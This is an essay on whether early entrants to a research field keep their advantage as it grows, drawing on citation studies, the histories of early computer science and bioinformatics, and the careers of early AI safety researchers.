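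Citations were highest for papers from the stage after a field's creation, when other researchers were taking it up but before its share of papers peaked. This doesn't fit well with Price's model, in which the very first papers should do best. The best time to publish may be just after the pioneers, when there is earlier work to build on and most of the readers are still to come.

A field whose share of the archive halved over six years in this study was also still publishing as many papers as before, because the total number of papers doubled in that time. Its pioneers would have kept their audience while losing ground to people in newer fields.

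Singh, Tupikina and colleagues (2023), in *Charting mobility patterns in the scientific knowledge landscape*, used the same archive to follow 11,826 researchers as they moved between subjects, dividing them into explorers, who ranged widely, and exploiters, who kept returning to one or two areas. Explorers tended to publish at earlier stages of a field's life, but they didn't publish more papers than exploiters, and their most-cited papers had no more citations. This comparison shows no large reward for entering fields early, though explorers may have left each field too soon to benefit.

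### Status earned in another field

Some latecomers arrive with imported status, which is a reputation earned in one field and accepted by people in another. A famous statistician who turns to a young field may never have published in it, but she already has students, funders who trust her and a name that journalists recognise. On Arthur's staircase, she starts near the top. Some of the eminent newcomers to AI safety arrived this way.

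Status earned in another field should matter most where the people awarding posts can't judge the work. University committees and large donors may have heard of the statistician but not of anyone who has spent ten years in the new field. The early entrants' reputations are strongest among colleagues who know their work.

Reputation doesn't guarantee good work in a new subject. In a 2025 paper in *Nature*, Ryan Hill, Dashun Wang and colleagues described a "pivot penalty": the further researchers move from their earlier work, the less impact their new research has. *Evaluation 1 of "Adaptability and the Pivot Penalty in Science and Technology"* (2025), an outside review, praises the study's data and broad scope but suggests other possible causes. For example, journals' preferences may have changed, or the rewards of moving may take longer to appear.

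Changing disciplines puts people at a disadvantage even before they have a reputation to lose. *The Costs of Early-career Disciplinary Pivots* (2026) finds that applicants to PhD programmes are less likely to get in if they are changing disciplines. The disadvantage is about three quarters smaller for those recommended by someone who publishes in the new discipline. This is only suggestive evidence that the recommendation helps, because these applicants may already know more about the subject. Those who change disciplines and enrol are also less likely to graduate, and no more likely to produce exceptional research.

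The penalty should therefore be largest for people who come from distant subjects and know nobody in the new field. An eminent newcomer can avoid part of it by hiring or co-authoring with people already in the field. This gives early entrants some bargaining power, since they can vouch for newcomers and supply the knowledge that newcomers lack. But the eminent newcomer may get most of the credit for their joint papers because of the Matthew effect.

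Early entrants may also have faced the penalty for coming from another field, since a new field has no graduates of its own. Unlike later entrants, they had no established specialists to compete with.

Researchers seem to benefit from moving a short distance towards a growing area, but usually not from a long move into an unfamiliar discipline. Machine learning researchers did better by moving away from their old work, and they probably escaped the pivot penalty because they stayed at the same conferences and moved in the same direction as the whole field. Similarly, the outsiders who entered a subfield after its star scientist died were already life scientists.

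### Conditions that favour early entrants or newcomers

Early entrants should keep their lead most easily where a field grows by adding people who ask the same questions and use the same methods. Newcomers then have a reason to cite the founding papers, and the early entrants' experience stays useful. This protection takes time to develop. Citation rankings still change a good deal in a field that publishes 1,000 papers a year. An early entrant whose work is not well known by the time the field becomes very large may have missed the chance to establish it.

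Newcomers have the advantage when growth follows a new method that anyone can check. *Slowed canonical progress in large fields of science (PNAS)* (2021), a blog post about Chu and Evans's study, points out that deep learning and the gene-editing tool CRISPR spread quickly even in large fields, because individual researchers or small laboratories could try them and see that they worked. New theories are harder to test, so their reception depends more on who proposes them. If that is right, early entrants' lead is safest in fields where good work is hard to tell from bad.

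How money reaches a field also affects whether early entrants keep their lead. If one funder relies on a panel of the founder's former students, outsiders will probably stay away even after the founder has gone. A second funder with its own reviewers would give outsiders another source of money. But it might prefer famous people from other disciplines, and early entrants could then lose posts to them while unknown newcomers gained little.

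The outcome is hardest to predict in a field that grows quickly while its methods keep changing. Early entrants will probably keep their existing citations and name recognition. To continue leading the research, they would need to keep learning new methods and accept a few less productive years each time. The evidence from machine learning suggests that those with the most publications will be the slowest to do this.

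## Early computer science and early bioinformatics

Computer science and bioinformatics, which uses computers to analyse biological data, both started small and grew fast while their methods kept changing. Their histories show how particular people got their posts and which mechanisms could explain it. They aren't controlled tests, though, because nobody can compare the pioneers with identical people who joined later.

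People count as early entrants to computer science here if they joined the field before 1968, when a committee of its professional society, the Association for Computing Machinery (ACM), recommended a model degree course. For bioinformatics, the cut-off is 1995, just before the number of advertised jobs began to rise rapidly.

### Staffing the first department

Purdue University founded the first computer science department in the United States in 1962, four years before anyone earned a PhD there in the subject. Its staff had to come from other disciplines, as Rice and Rosen recount in *Computer Sciences at Purdue University 1962 to 2000* (2002). The head, Samuel Conte, had been managing programming at the Aerospace Corporation. He started with three young professors already at Purdue, with doctorates in electrical engineering, mathematics and information sciences. Saul Rosen and John Rice,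 who joined over the next two years, were mathematicians who had worked in industry.

Rice University also improvised. Its first computer science class, in 1964, apparently came from the Department of Philosophy, Psychology and Education, according to Rice History Corner's *Rice's First Computer Science Class, 1964* (2020). The teacher, John Alan Robinson, had degrees in classics and philosophy and had worked on computer applications at the chemical company DuPont. The class attracted 37 students, and another 15 people, many of them professors, sat in.

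Personal connections helped people get positions. Conte, Rosen and Felix Haas, the head of mathematical sciences at Purdue, had all taught at Wayne State University in the mid-1950s. Rosen asked Conte only about consulting work, but Conte suggested that he join the new department.

Several founders later held important posts for many years. Conte led the department for 17 years. Rosen ran the university's computing centre and was the first managing editor of the ACM's main magazine. Rice founded an ACM journal and edited it for 18 years. People who had joined before 1968 headed the department for about 30 of its first 34 years.

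Early computer scientists rose to senior posts partly because they were still in their departments when the posts opened. When the headship of Purdue's computer science department fell vacant in 1983, the university found only three outside candidates worth interviewing. Two turned the job down, and the third said an offer would be a waste of effort. After a year and a half as acting head, Rice agreed to take the post permanently. This fits promotion by length of service better than the Matthew effect, since nobody was competing with him for the job.

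Other early entrants gained less. Don Novotny and Rosemary Stemmler taught in the department's first year, but as instructors, not professors. Students of programming systems had a harder time than those who studied theory or numerical methods, because Purdue's mathematicians still controlled the PhD and expected computer science students to pass exams designed for mathematicians. Some promising systems students gave up on the degree, and nobody completed a PhD in programming systems until 1969.

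Rice and Rosen name twelve faculty members who joined before 1968. Five of them were still in the department in 1989, while none of the 19 people hired between 1968 and 1975 were. But leaving Purdue was often a good move. Peter Denning arrived in 1972, became head of the department in 1979 and was president of the ACM by 1981. When he left Purdue in 1983, he had risen higher in the profession than most of the department's founders.

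The history's weakness is that Rice and Rosen were writing about their own department, as early entrants who had stayed and succeeded. People who tried computer science in 1963 and went back to mathematics are much less likely to appear in it.

### A shortage of professors

Enrollment in computer science grew faster than universities could hire people to teach it. In 1979 Jerome Feldman and William Sutherland warned the National Science Foundation that experimental computer science in universities was in trouble. The following year the heads of PhD-granting departments met at Snowbird, Utah, to discuss the staff shortage.

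Eric Roberts, who taught computer science at the time, quotes the Snowbird report in Stanford's *What happened during the downturn in the 1980s?* According to the report, American and Canadian universities produced 248 computer science PhDs in 1979. Fewer than 100 of these graduates chose academic careers, and they had more than 650 posts to choose from.

Firms were hiring professors as well as the students who might have replaced them. People compared this to a farmer eating the seed corn needed for next year's crop. Denning's *Eating Our Seed Corn* (1981) reports that 53 departments averaged 3.6 open posts each in the 1979–80 hiring season, half of them new and half to replace people who had left. The departments filled an average of 2.5 posts each.

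That success rate is higher than the Snowbird figures suggest. If all 83 surveyed departments did equally well, they would have filled about 200 posts, more than twice the number of new PhDs who went into academia. Most of the people they hired must have come from other departments, industry or other disciplines. When one department hired from another, it only moved the vacancy to that department.

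The shortage also meant that early professors gained little of the seniority that growth usually brings. Student demand was rising by 15 to 20 per cent a year, but the number of computer science professors with PhDs rose only from 805 in 1975 to 837 in 1979, about 1 per cent a year. Early professors therefore gained very few junior colleagues, and growth mostly gave them more teaching. At Purdue, a final-year course in numerical analysis had about 150 students and one half-time assistant to mark their work.

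Scarcity did raise the pay people could get by changing jobs. *Computer Manpower*, a 1982 NSF paper by Curtis, mentions computer professionals who had doubled their salaries this way. Wellesley College made six offers in one year before anyone accepted, mostly because the candidates had better-paid offers from firms or other universities. Roberts, who was then chairing Wellesley's new department, later left for a research laboratory, after the college had restricted entry to the course and teaching had become less enjoyable.

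The effect on promotion is less clear. Universities were desperate for staff, but Curtis reports an NSF survey in which academics gave the uncertainty of tenure as one of their reasons for leaving. They also complained of heavy teaching and poor support for research. These problems mattered more to them than salary.

Universities had particular trouble evaluating research on software and hardware, which took a lot of effort and was slow to produce ordinary journal articles. This counted against people up for promotion. Uncertainty about quality seems to have hurt people in a new speciality who were judged by colleagues from older ones, although such uncertainty is supposed to favour those with an established name.

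The number of graduates eventually caught up. According to the Computing Research Association, which represents North American computing departments, the NSF and companies paid for equipment and doctoral students, some of whom had to promise to pursue academic careers. Annual PhD production rose from about 250 in 1980 to about 1,000 in 1990. The National Academies pointed out that sources define the field differently, so the exact numbers are uncertain, but all the sources show a large increase.

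Universities also retrained people from other subjects. In the summer of 1984 nearly 400 academics, many of them mathematicians, physicists and chemists, took courses in how to teach computing, the shortest of which lasted two weeks. At Southeast Missouri State University, none of the 13 computer science faculty had a doctorate in the subject. Roberts says that people from outside the field soon held most of the posts at less prestigious universities and liberal arts colleges. A chemist could therefore move into computer science 20 years after its first entrants and keep a permanent job.

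Later generations also had a favourable job market. Stanford's *Resources for the CS Capacity Crisis*, which covers the enrolment boom of the 2010s, puts the number of open faculty posts at about five times the number of candidates. Someone who wanted to teach computer science in 2018 had nearly as many openings as someone who graduated in 1979, but probably had many more people ahead of them for senior posts.

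### Whether early departments kept their rank

Purdue had the first computer science department, and through the 1970s it was consistently rated among the top ten in the country. By the end of the 1980s it had dropped to the high teens. It lost ten faculty members in 1983 and 1984, including five full professors, and replaced them with eight people, none above associate professor. Rice and Rosen thought those who left would have made one of the better departments in the country by themselves.

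They blame the university for admitting too many students and providing too little space and equipment. Purdue's staff thought leading rivals were getting $15 million or $30 million for a new building and 20 new posts. Rice headed the department during the recovery and later fell out with his dean over resources, so he was hardly neutral, but Roberts reaches the same conclusion about the effect of student numbers. Being first gave Purdue a reputation, but that was not enough to keep its staff once other universities spent more.

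Many American computer science professors trained at just four universities: Berkeley, Carnegie Mellon, MIT and Stanford. It isn't obvious that their position comes from early entry. Carnegie Mellon and Stanford had computer science departments by the late 1960s, but Purdue's was older. Curtis notes that MIT and Berkeley didn't appear in the NSF's statistics on computer science departments, because they taught the subject jointly with electrical engineering. Both universities had the money and reputation to attract good people whatever the department was called.

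Once a department is on top, hiring can keep it there. The main evidence comes from data that Aaron Clauset, Samuel Arbesman and Daniel Larremore used in a 2015 study of faculty hiring. *Prestige drives epistemic inequality in the diffusion of scientific ideas* (2018) describes the computer science data, which show where 5,032 professors trained and where they worked in 2011–12. They cover all 205 computer science departments in the United States and Canada that award PhDs.

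In *Gender, Productivity, and Prestige in Computer Science Faculty Hiring Networks*, Way (2016) modelled 2,659 hires in the same departments. The strongest direct influences on where people got jobs were the prestige of the university that trained them, relative to the one that hired them, and how much they had published. People from obscure departments therefore started at a disadvantage, though a good publication record could help them.

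Lee, Clauset and Larremore (2021), in *The Dynamics of Faculty Hiring Networks*, simulated five ways in which hiring might reinforce prestige. The simulation that best matched real networks combined a preference for universities that are prestigious everywhere with a preference for those that are favoured locally. This is cumulative advantage for institutions. A department that began producing PhDs in 1966 could have placed several generations of graduates, who would hire more of its graduates, before a department founded in 1985 had placed any.

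These studies can't show whether that happened. In *Quantifying hierarchy and dynamics in US faculty hiring and retention*, Wapman, Zhang and colleagues (2022) extended the work to every discipline and found stark inequalities in which universities produce professors, but their data cover 2011 to 2020, when computer science departments were up to 58 years old. A steep hierarchy in 2011 could mean either that the first departments had stayed on top since the 1960s or that rich universities had overtaken them in the 1980s. Nobody appears to have tested whether a department's founding date predicts its later rank.

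### Computer scientists who started between 1970 and 2000

The evidence is much better for individual researchers, though not for the founders. Lietz, Jadidi and colleagues (2023), in *Individual and gender inequality in computer science*, followed about 300,000 people who published their first computer science paper between 1970 and 2000. They tracked each person for 15 years, so older cohorts had no extra time to collect citations. They also included everyone who quit, which removes the worst of the survivorship bias.

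Joining computer science early does not appear to have been an advantage. After the first three years of their careers, people who started in the 1990s gained a few more citations than those who started in the early 1970s, though the effect was tiny. In the model that accounted for early achievements and the help of senior co-authors, a person's early citations had about 18 times as large an effect as their starting year.

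Lietz and colleagues suggest that later cohorts did better because the field was publishing more papers with longer reference lists, which produced more citations overall. If so, a scientist from the 1990s could have had more citations than one from the 1970s but a smaller share of the total, as happens to individual papers in a growing field. The result does rule out a large advantage in raw citations for people who started in 1970 over people who started in 2000, but it doesn't cover people who started in 1962.

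Early entrants were also no more likely to keep publishing. About 59 per cent of all researchers dropped out, meaning that they published nothing for at least ten consecutive years. The rate was higher in the oldest cohorts and levelled off in the mid-1980s. The year of entry had no effect in the statistical model of dropping out, probably because the later cohorts were so much larger that they dominated the estimate. Many dropouts were probably students who published one paper and took a job in industry, so dropping out often did not mean failure.

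The study also measured how closely a researcher's output in one year was related to their total up to the year before. In the 1970 cohort, researchers with twice as many past papers published about 23 per cent more in a typical year. In the 2000 cohort, they published about twice as many. Researchers with twice as many past citations received about 74 per cent more new citations in the 1970 cohort, and about twice as many in the 2000 cohort.

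These figures apply only to people who had reached a minimum number of papers or citations, and that minimum rose over the decades. It would have been easier to reach in 1970, but success then compounded more slowly, at least for publications. This contradicts the common view that success compounds fastest while a field is small, but it agrees with the cancer research topics in which preferential attachment was stronger in older fields.

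Lasting differences in ability could produce the same pattern, as is always possible with career records. A more competitive field might also have pushed out everyone except those who publish steadily, which would tie each year's output more closely to past output even if past success did not cause later success.

Having a co-author with a strong citation record in the first three years was one of the best predictors of later citations. Early entrants who become established can therefore pass on some of their advantage to newcomers, although eminent researchers may also be good at choosing promising collaborators.

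### Margaret Dayhoff's protein atlas

Bioinformatics had pioneers in the same decade as computer science, but it took much longer to become a profession. The best known of them, Margaret Dayhoff, wrote Comprotein with Robert Ledley. *Application of artificial intelligence in life science* calls it the first bioinformatics software. Chemists at the time could read only short pieces of a protein, and the program worked out how the pieces fitted together.

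Ledley founded the National Biomedical Research Foundation and recruited Dayhoff and Richard Eck to edit a regular collection of protein sequences, as *The Roots of Bioinformatics in Protein Evolution* describes. The first edition, in 1965, contained 65 proteins, all that Dayhoff could find. *GSA and BIGD*, an account of biological databases, treats it as the prototype of the first protein sequence database.

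Dayhoff also used families of related proteins to work out how readily evolution replaces each of the amino acids that make up proteins with each of the others. She turned the results into a table of scores that researchers still use to compare proteins. A program lines up two proteins and adds the scores for each pair of amino acids. A high total suggests that the proteins share an ancestor.

Some early bioinformatics work has become so basic to the field that researchers no longer cite it. The amino acid abbreviations in Comprotein, for example, later developed into the one-letter code that biologists use every day, generally without thinking about where it came from. Merton called this pattern obliteration by incorporation.

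Dayhoff became influential without holding a powerful post. In the 1960s no university had a bioinformatics department for her to run, and Ledley ran the foundation where she worked. She died in 1983, the year before her database went online and more than a decade before the boom in jobs. Much of her recognition has come since her death. The Biophysical Society gives an award in her name, and so does the Society for Molecular Biology and Evolution, whose award is for mid-career researchers (*Society for Molecular Biology and Evolution, Council and Business Meetings, 2017*). *Revisiting Eck and Dayhoff's Building Block Model of Ferredoxin Evolution*, an article for the centenary of her birth, credits her with laying the foundation for many aspects of the modern field.

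Dayhoff's career supports the claim that early papers can have a lasting advantage. It also shows why this differs from the claim that early researchers do, since growth can only create senior posts for people who are still around to fill them. The bioinformatics boom came 30 years after Dayhoff's first atlas, while the worst of the staff shortage at Purdue's computer science department came a little over 20 years after the department was founded.

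Amos Bairoch entered the field at a better time than Dayhoff, two decades after her but about ten years before the boom. In 1986, as a graduate student at the University of Geneva, he began a rival protein database called Swiss-Prot, adding notes by hand on what each protein did. In 2025 he received the International Society for Computational Biology's award for senior scientists. *The 2025 ISCB Accomplishments by a Senior Scientist Award* (Wiper, 2025) attributes the award to his leadership in building the field's resources and infrastructure. Dayhoff's earlier database evidently didn't stop a student from building a career on a second one.

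### The bioinformatics boom and its end

By the mid-1990s, laboratories were producing genetic data faster than biologists could analyse it. Stephan and Black, in *Bioinformatics*, counted 209 jobs advertised in the journal *Science* in 1996 and 354 in 1997. Special supplements full of advertisements from one drug company, SmithKline Beecham, inflated both totals, but the number in an ordinary month also rose from 12 to 25.

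People who were already in the field benefited from drug companies' hiring. SmithKline hired David Searls from the University of Pennsylvania in 1995. Soon afterwards it recruited three other established researchers: Chris Rawlings, who worked for a cancer charity in London, Randall Smith of Baylor College of Medicine, and James Fickett of the government laboratory at Los Alamos. Merck's head of computational biology was a physicist, so firms were also willing to look outside the field.

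Only 36 universities advertised in *Science* over the two years, compared with 90 firms. Stephan and Black surveyed training programmes and learned where 42 recent students and postdocs had gone. Seven had taken academic jobs, one had gone to a government-sponsored institution, and 34 were in the private sector, including four at firms they had started. Of the eight new PhDs whose pay was known, seven earned more than $70,000, a high salary for the life sciences at the time.

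Life science departments were slow to respond because their size depended more on research grants than on jobs for graduates. The US National Institutes of Health was supporting more than 25,000 research grants a year, but only 96 of its standard R01 grants had both "computational" and "biology" among their keywords. The keyword search would have missed some relevant work, but probably not enough to change the conclusion. An early bioinformatician at a university therefore had skills that companies badly wanted, but few grants were aimed at those skills. As companies hired academics, the programmes training their successors also suffered, and people again complained about eating the seed corn.

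Meanwhile, a National Research Council committee was warning of a "crisis of expectation" among young life scientists, who outnumbered the available posts and often worked in the same buildings as the bioinformaticians. A new PhD's prospects depended heavily on the balance of jobs and candidates in their speciality, so it is easy to mistake the benefits of a shortage of candidates for a reward for entering a field early.

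Funders and universities then expanded training very quickly. A follow-up survey by Black and Stephan (2004), published in *Bioinformatics*, found the following changes over four years.

| | 1999 | 2003 |
|---|---|---|
| Known training programmes | 21 | 74 |
| Doctoral programmes | 9 | 24 |
| Students in the programmes that replied | 169 | 881 |

The student numbers are too low for both years because about 40 per cent of the programmes didn't reply. Those that didn't reply in 2003 were mostly new, so the true increase was probably larger.

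Enthusiasm for bioinformatics had far outpaced the number of jobs. Websites and magazines were repeating a forecast that the United States would need to fill 20,000 bioinformatics posts by 2005. In *Training for the Bioinformatics Boon*, Park quotes a Harvard instructor who saw a "huge need" for people with the right skills. One programme that replied to the 2003 survey had received 170 applications for 16 places and expected more the next year.

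But by 2003 *Science* carried fewer bioinformatics advertisements than in 1997. Salaries had risen since 1999, but the large premium over other jobs had almost disappeared. Black and Stephan titled a later article *Bioinformatics Training Programs Are Hot but the Labor Market Is Not* (2005).

During the slump, many of the remaining jobs in industry required considerable experience, and the strongest demand came from universities looking for staff to teach in the new programmes. Someone who had trained in 1994 could have earned a high salary during the shortage and then become a professor of the subject. Their students would have faced a shrinking market in industry. One would expect this to happen to people who join a field just before it slows down, although here a collapse in demand from biotechnology firms made things worse.

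Early entry clearly helped people get jobs in these years. According to the survey, experience was scarce in 1996 because so few people had been able to acquire it, which gave early entrants an advantage unrelated to fame. Their experience kept some of its value after basic training became common.

### Who came to lead bioinformatics

Early specialists didn't get all the leading posts during the boom. Michael Ashburner, a fruit-fly geneticist, was director of research at the European Bioinformatics Institute in the 1990s. He observed that almost everyone in bioinformatics had come from another field. In such a field, an early specialist and a newly arrived, established biologist may both be self-taught, but the biologist is better known.

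Some early specialists did reach the top of their field. In 1978 Ruth Nussinov published a well-known method for predicting how RNA molecules fold. She won the International Society for Computational Biology's senior award in 2018, when she was a principal investigator at the National Cancer Institute and an emeritus professor of human molecular genetics and biochemistry (Fogg, Kovats and Shamir, 2018, *2018 ISCB accomplishments by a senior scientist award*). Bonnie Berger won it in 2019. *Bonnie Berger named ISCB 2019 ISCB Accomplishments by a Senior Scientist Award* lists her fellowships of the main American societies for computing and mathematics and her Dayhoff award from the Biophysical Society. Like Nussinov, Bairoch, who won in 2025, had specialised before the boom.

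A society chose these three people for their success, so they can't show how often early specialists rose to the top. No study seems to have followed bioinformatics cohorts as Lietz and colleagues followed computer scientists. Such a study would be awkward to do because many pioneers published in biology journals and had no common job title. The Howard Hughes study had a similar problem with its computational biologists.

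### Who controlled the posts

Computer science gained control of its own faculty positions fairly early. Purdue's department had its own budget by 1969 and soon set its own PhD requirements. Because student numbers were growing, the department had a strong case for more professors, even when it couldn't find any to hire. Conte, Rice and Denning each became head of the department, which would not have existed without the field's growth.

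Bioinformatics was spread across computer science, mathematics and biology departments, often in different faculties of the same university. Stephan and Black ask which departments would get the new posts and who would decide on tenure. Programmes were still hard to start after the boom. In the 2003 survey, 30 of the 44 programmes that replied described problems in setting up, most often with university administrators. A bioinformatician interviewed by the ISCB, the field's international society, said the biggest obstacle of their career was fitting into an ordinary department. Computer scientists and biologists each took them for a member of the other field.

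This should affect who benefits from growth. A computer science department choosing a new professor compares candidates who are known to other computer scientists, so 15 years in the field count for a lot. A biology department choosing its first bioinformatician may be more impressed by a distinguished biologist who has recently learned to program. Ashburner's career fits that idea, but one career can't establish it. The retrained chemists also show that computer science took in outsiders when it had no choice.

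Early entrants' skills also became outdated at different rates. Purdue's early staff included several numerical analysts, whose work needed little more than paper and punched cards. During the 1970s computer science shifted towards experiments with computer systems, which required laboratories, and courses went out of date within a few years. Dayhoff's scoring table, by contrast, has outlasted several generations of computers. An early entrant who builds something others can keep using is less vulnerable to changes in method than one whose standing depends on knowing current techniques.

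In both fields, early entrants could reach senior posts in industry instead of at a university. Searls and his colleagues at SmithKline rose because of the boom, as did many of the computer scientists who left teaching around 1980. Studies based on publications are likely to miss some of this success and may count someone who became a research director at 40 as a dropout.

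## What became of the early entrants to AI safety

AI safety has no standard degree or membership list, so researchers must decide who counts as an early entrant before they can study how those people fared. Listing them from memory is unreliable, because the people who stayed and became known are easier to remember.

### Periods of entry

Richard Ngo, a researcher who has worked on AI safety and AI governance, groups people in the field by when they arrived. He divides the earliest group, active before about 2015, into founders, who set up the first institutions and spread the main ideas, and an "old guard" who joined or supported them. His eleven founders include Eliezer Yudkowsky of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), the philosopher Nick Bostrom, and Shane Legg, a co-founder of the AI company DeepMind.

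The next group arrived between about 2015 and 2020, when the field became more professional and its members began trying to expand it. Bostrom had just published his book *Superintelligence*, OpenAI launched, and DeepMind started a safety team. Ngo puts himself in this group and calls everyone who came later a newcomer. He admits that he based these groupings on fuzzy intuitions and gossip, and that he knows the newcomers least well.

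Other accounts divide the periods differently. *How did the AI Safety talent pipeline come to work so well?* (Acelas, 2025) ends the founding period in 2016 and starts the latest one in 2022. In a talk on the field's history, Ngo himself ended the first wave in 2013. Someone who joined in 2014 is therefore a pioneer under two of the three schemes and a second-wave recruit under the one in Ngo's talk.

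Early entrants to AI safety are defined here as people who were working on it by the end of 2016. This cutoff is generous by Ngo's standards, but it allows the use of three lists of names from 2015 and 2016, when nobody could know who would succeed.

### Three lists from 2015 and 2016

The most useful list of early entrants comes from a grant competition that the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit, ran mostly with Elon Musk's money. The institute received about 300 applications for a total of around $100 million and invited roughly the strongest quarter to submit full proposals (Future of Life Institute, 2015). *$11M AI safety research program launched* lists the 37 winning project leads.

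Some of the 37 were already eminent. Manuela Veloso was a past president of the Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence, Thomas Dietterich was its president at the time, and Francesca Rossi was president of the International Joint Conference on Artificial Intelligence. If they hold senior posts today, early entry to AI safety is unlikely to be the main reason. Others were only loosely attached to the field. Michael Wellman's project dealt with trading algorithms and Michael Webb's with tax policy in an automated economy, so if either went back to those subjects full time, it would be odd to say he had left AI safety.

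One of the 37, Paul Christiano, has risen to the top of the field. In *Paul Christiano*, Patel (2026) introduces him as head of the Alignment Research Center, a former head of AI safety at the US government's AI Safety Institute, and a new member of OpenAI's board.

The second list is the author line of "Concrete Problems in AI Safety", a 2016 paper that set out practical research problems. At least five of its six authors have held prominent posts. Dario Amodei and Chris Olah went on to co-found Anthropic, John Schulman had already co-founded OpenAI, and Jacob Steinhardt became a professor at Berkeley. Christiano was the fifth, and the remaining author was Dan Mané.

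Five out of six is weaker evidence for early entry than it sounds. People think of tracing these authors because the paper is famous, and nobody would pick a forgotten safety paper from the same year. Choosing this group therefore reintroduces survivorship bias, so the grant list is a better guide even though its results are less striking.

Attendance records from six MIRI research workshops in 2016 are a reasonable substitute for a list of an early training cohort, since no such list has the same standing. The Future of Life Institute's *2015 AI Safety Grant Program* names the 44 people who attended, because its grants helped pay for the workshops. Seven worked for MIRI and four for Bostrom's Future of Humanity Institute in Oxford, while the rest came from universities, companies and other non-profits or had no affiliation. Half attended only one workshop. Attending a weekend workshop took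 much less commitment than leading a funded project, so this list should include more people who later lost interest.

Jan Leike, one of the 44, attended two of the workshops and later co-led a large alignment team at OpenAI. Singling him out for that would repeat the mistake the list is meant to prevent.

The table counts a post only if a source from autumn 2026 confirms it.

| Group | People | Confirmed in a leading post | Confirmed working elsewhere | Unchecked |
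|---|---|---|---|---|
| Authors of "Concrete Problems" | 6 | 1 | 0 | 5 |
| Project leads funded in 2015 | 37 | 1 | 0 | 36 |
| Workshop participants in 2016 | 44 | 0 | 0 | 44 |

The confirmed post in each of the first two rows is Christiano's, since he and Steinhardt are on both lists. The people in the last column were not looked up, and some of them very probably hold leading posts. One in 37 is therefore a minimum, and the true share could be many times higher. The three lists contain 78 different people, so a complete count would be a small job, but nobody appears to have published one.

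At least four of the 37 won later awards. Conn (2018), in *$2 Million Donated to Keep Artificial General Intelligence Beneficial and Robust*, lists ten winners of the institute's second round, of whom only Stefano Ermon and Owain Evans had also won in 2015. The second round had a narrower focus, so many of the earlier winners may not have applied. Two more of the 37, Percy Liang and Steinhardt, hold fellowships from Schmidt Sciences, another philanthropic funder, according to its *Fellows Community* list. Whether four is a lot depends on how the unsuccessful finalists did, which is unknown.

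Old documents help identify forgotten researchers, but the three lists miss some of the funders, bloggers and company founders who shaped the field. Only six of the fifteen people Ngo names as founders or old guard appear on any of the lists. Legg worked for a company, so he could not enter the 2015 competition, which was open only to universities and non-profits. Holden Karnofsky was giving out grants rather than applying for them.

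### Institutions that closed or changed course

Bostrom founded the Future of Humanity Institute in 2005, and for years it was one of the very few places where someone could hold an academic job thinking about advanced AI. It closed in 2024, after Oxford's philosophy faculty had frozen its hiring and fundraising for several years. MIRI, which is older, survived, but in early 2024 it announced that it would prioritize policy and public communication over research because its leaders no longer expected technical work to succeed in time.

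These two organisations were at the centre of the early field. The largest grant of 2015, $1.5 million, went to Bostrom for a joint Oxford and Cambridge centre on AI policy. Another $250,000 went to a project at MIRI led by Benja Fallenstein. The two grants made up about a quarter of the first round's money, and a quarter of the 44 workshop participants worked for one organisation or the other. A young researcher who took a job at either of these institutions, the best known in the field, in 2016 would have seen it close or stop doing that kind of work within eight years.

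The closures did not necessarily hurt the people involved. Several had moved on long before, and the Oxford institute's Governance of AI Program had already become an independent organisation. But the closures do show that reputation can outlast a post. Bostrom lost his institute but is still the author of the field's best-known book. MIRI's technical programme wound down, yet Ngo considers Yudkowsky the person most able to make the public take the problem seriously. Merton's ratchet seems to hold for both men, although neither took the usual route of a university chair.

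New posts opened in the meantime, and some gave their holders power over other people's careers. Daniel Dewey helped to run the 2015 competition, to which Open Philanthropy, a large grant-maker, contributed. A year and a half after the projects began, Open Philanthropy reported that Dewey had become its programme officer for risks from advanced AI. The post was therefore already filled for anyone who entered the field five years later, even someone who might have done the job equally well.

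Safety jobs at AI companies have also been insecure. Stan (2026), in *OpenAI folds safety into research as head of safety exits*, reports that OpenAI merged its safety and research work under a new vice-president as its head of safety, Johannes Heidecke, was leaving. She describes this as the latest of many departures and disbanded teams. Two months later Christiano, an early entrant to the field, joined the company's non-profit board, with a role overseeing safety.

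In AI safety, a reorganisation can remove a leading post, whereas under the seniority model a post lasts as long as its holder wants it. Reorganisations therefore weaken the link between years of service and position. They may also help people with many contacts, who hear first about the next opening. Early entrants probably have the most contacts because they have had the longest to make them.

### Early to safety or early to language models

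Several of the best-known early entrants to AI safety also began working on language models early. In *Maybe it was worse to be right about AI*, henryaj points out that Christiano and Amodei, both early members of the effective altruism movement, helped to invent reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), which uses people's judgements of a model's answers to train it further. RLHF turned early language models into useful assistants. A small group from the same movement also realised early that language models would keep improving as companies made them larger.

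Language models then became one of the most valuable technologies in the world. Anyone who understood them in 2018 had excellent prospects, whatever they thought about safety. "Concrete Problems" had six authors, four of whom worked at Google or OpenAI when they wrote it, so they were well placed to benefit. Amodei had earlier worked on speech recognition at the Chinese company Baidu, and might well have reached a senior post in AI even if he had never thought about safety.

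Founding a company complicates matters further, because a founder doesn't have to wait for a vacancy or impress a hiring committee. Amodei and Olah helped found Anthropic rather than rising through its ranks, and the company then provided jobs for other people they knew. Ngo describes Anthropic as implicitly the cultural, financial and leadership centre of effective altruism. If he is right, the success of a few founders could explain the success of a much larger circle.

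Christiano's case is harder to explain this way, because his work on language models seems to have grown out of his interest in safety. His 2015 grant proposal was for AI systems that act as a human overseer would choose, without the overseer stepping in each time. Such a system must learn from limited human guidance what people would want. RLHF is a practical answer to much the same problem. He later led alignment research at OpenAI, which came to use RLHF in training its models.

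If concern about safety led him to work on human feedback, and that work led to his later jobs, then being early to safety caused his success through the experience it gave him with language models. A study that compared only people with equal experience of language models would miss that effect. But if OpenAI would have hired a gifted young computer scientist to work on language models anyway, his interest in safety was incidental. His career alone can't show which is true, because we can't observe how it would have gone without that interest.

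Christiano's most recent position, on the OpenAI board, is easier to interpret. In *Personal statement on joining the OpenAI board* (2026), he says he will serve on its Safety and Security Committee and hopes to contribute expertise on oversight. He also says that the AI industry, including OpenAI, is not on track to reduce the risk of losing control of AI to an acceptable level. Somebody known only for making language models work would be a less obvious choice for that role. The language-model explanation therefore seems strong for the founders of AI companies but weaker for people whose job is to check on those companies.

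MIRI's researchers are a useful comparison because they were early to safety but mostly not to language models. Their 2016 workshops covered subjects such as self-reference, decision theory and how a system might reason about its own future versions. Most safety research later moved towards experiments on real models, and MIRI stopped putting research first. Early entry apparently wasn't enough to keep that line of work at the centre of the field. Something similar happened to machine learning researchers who kept to their old methods after 2012, although MIRI is a single institution with unusual views.

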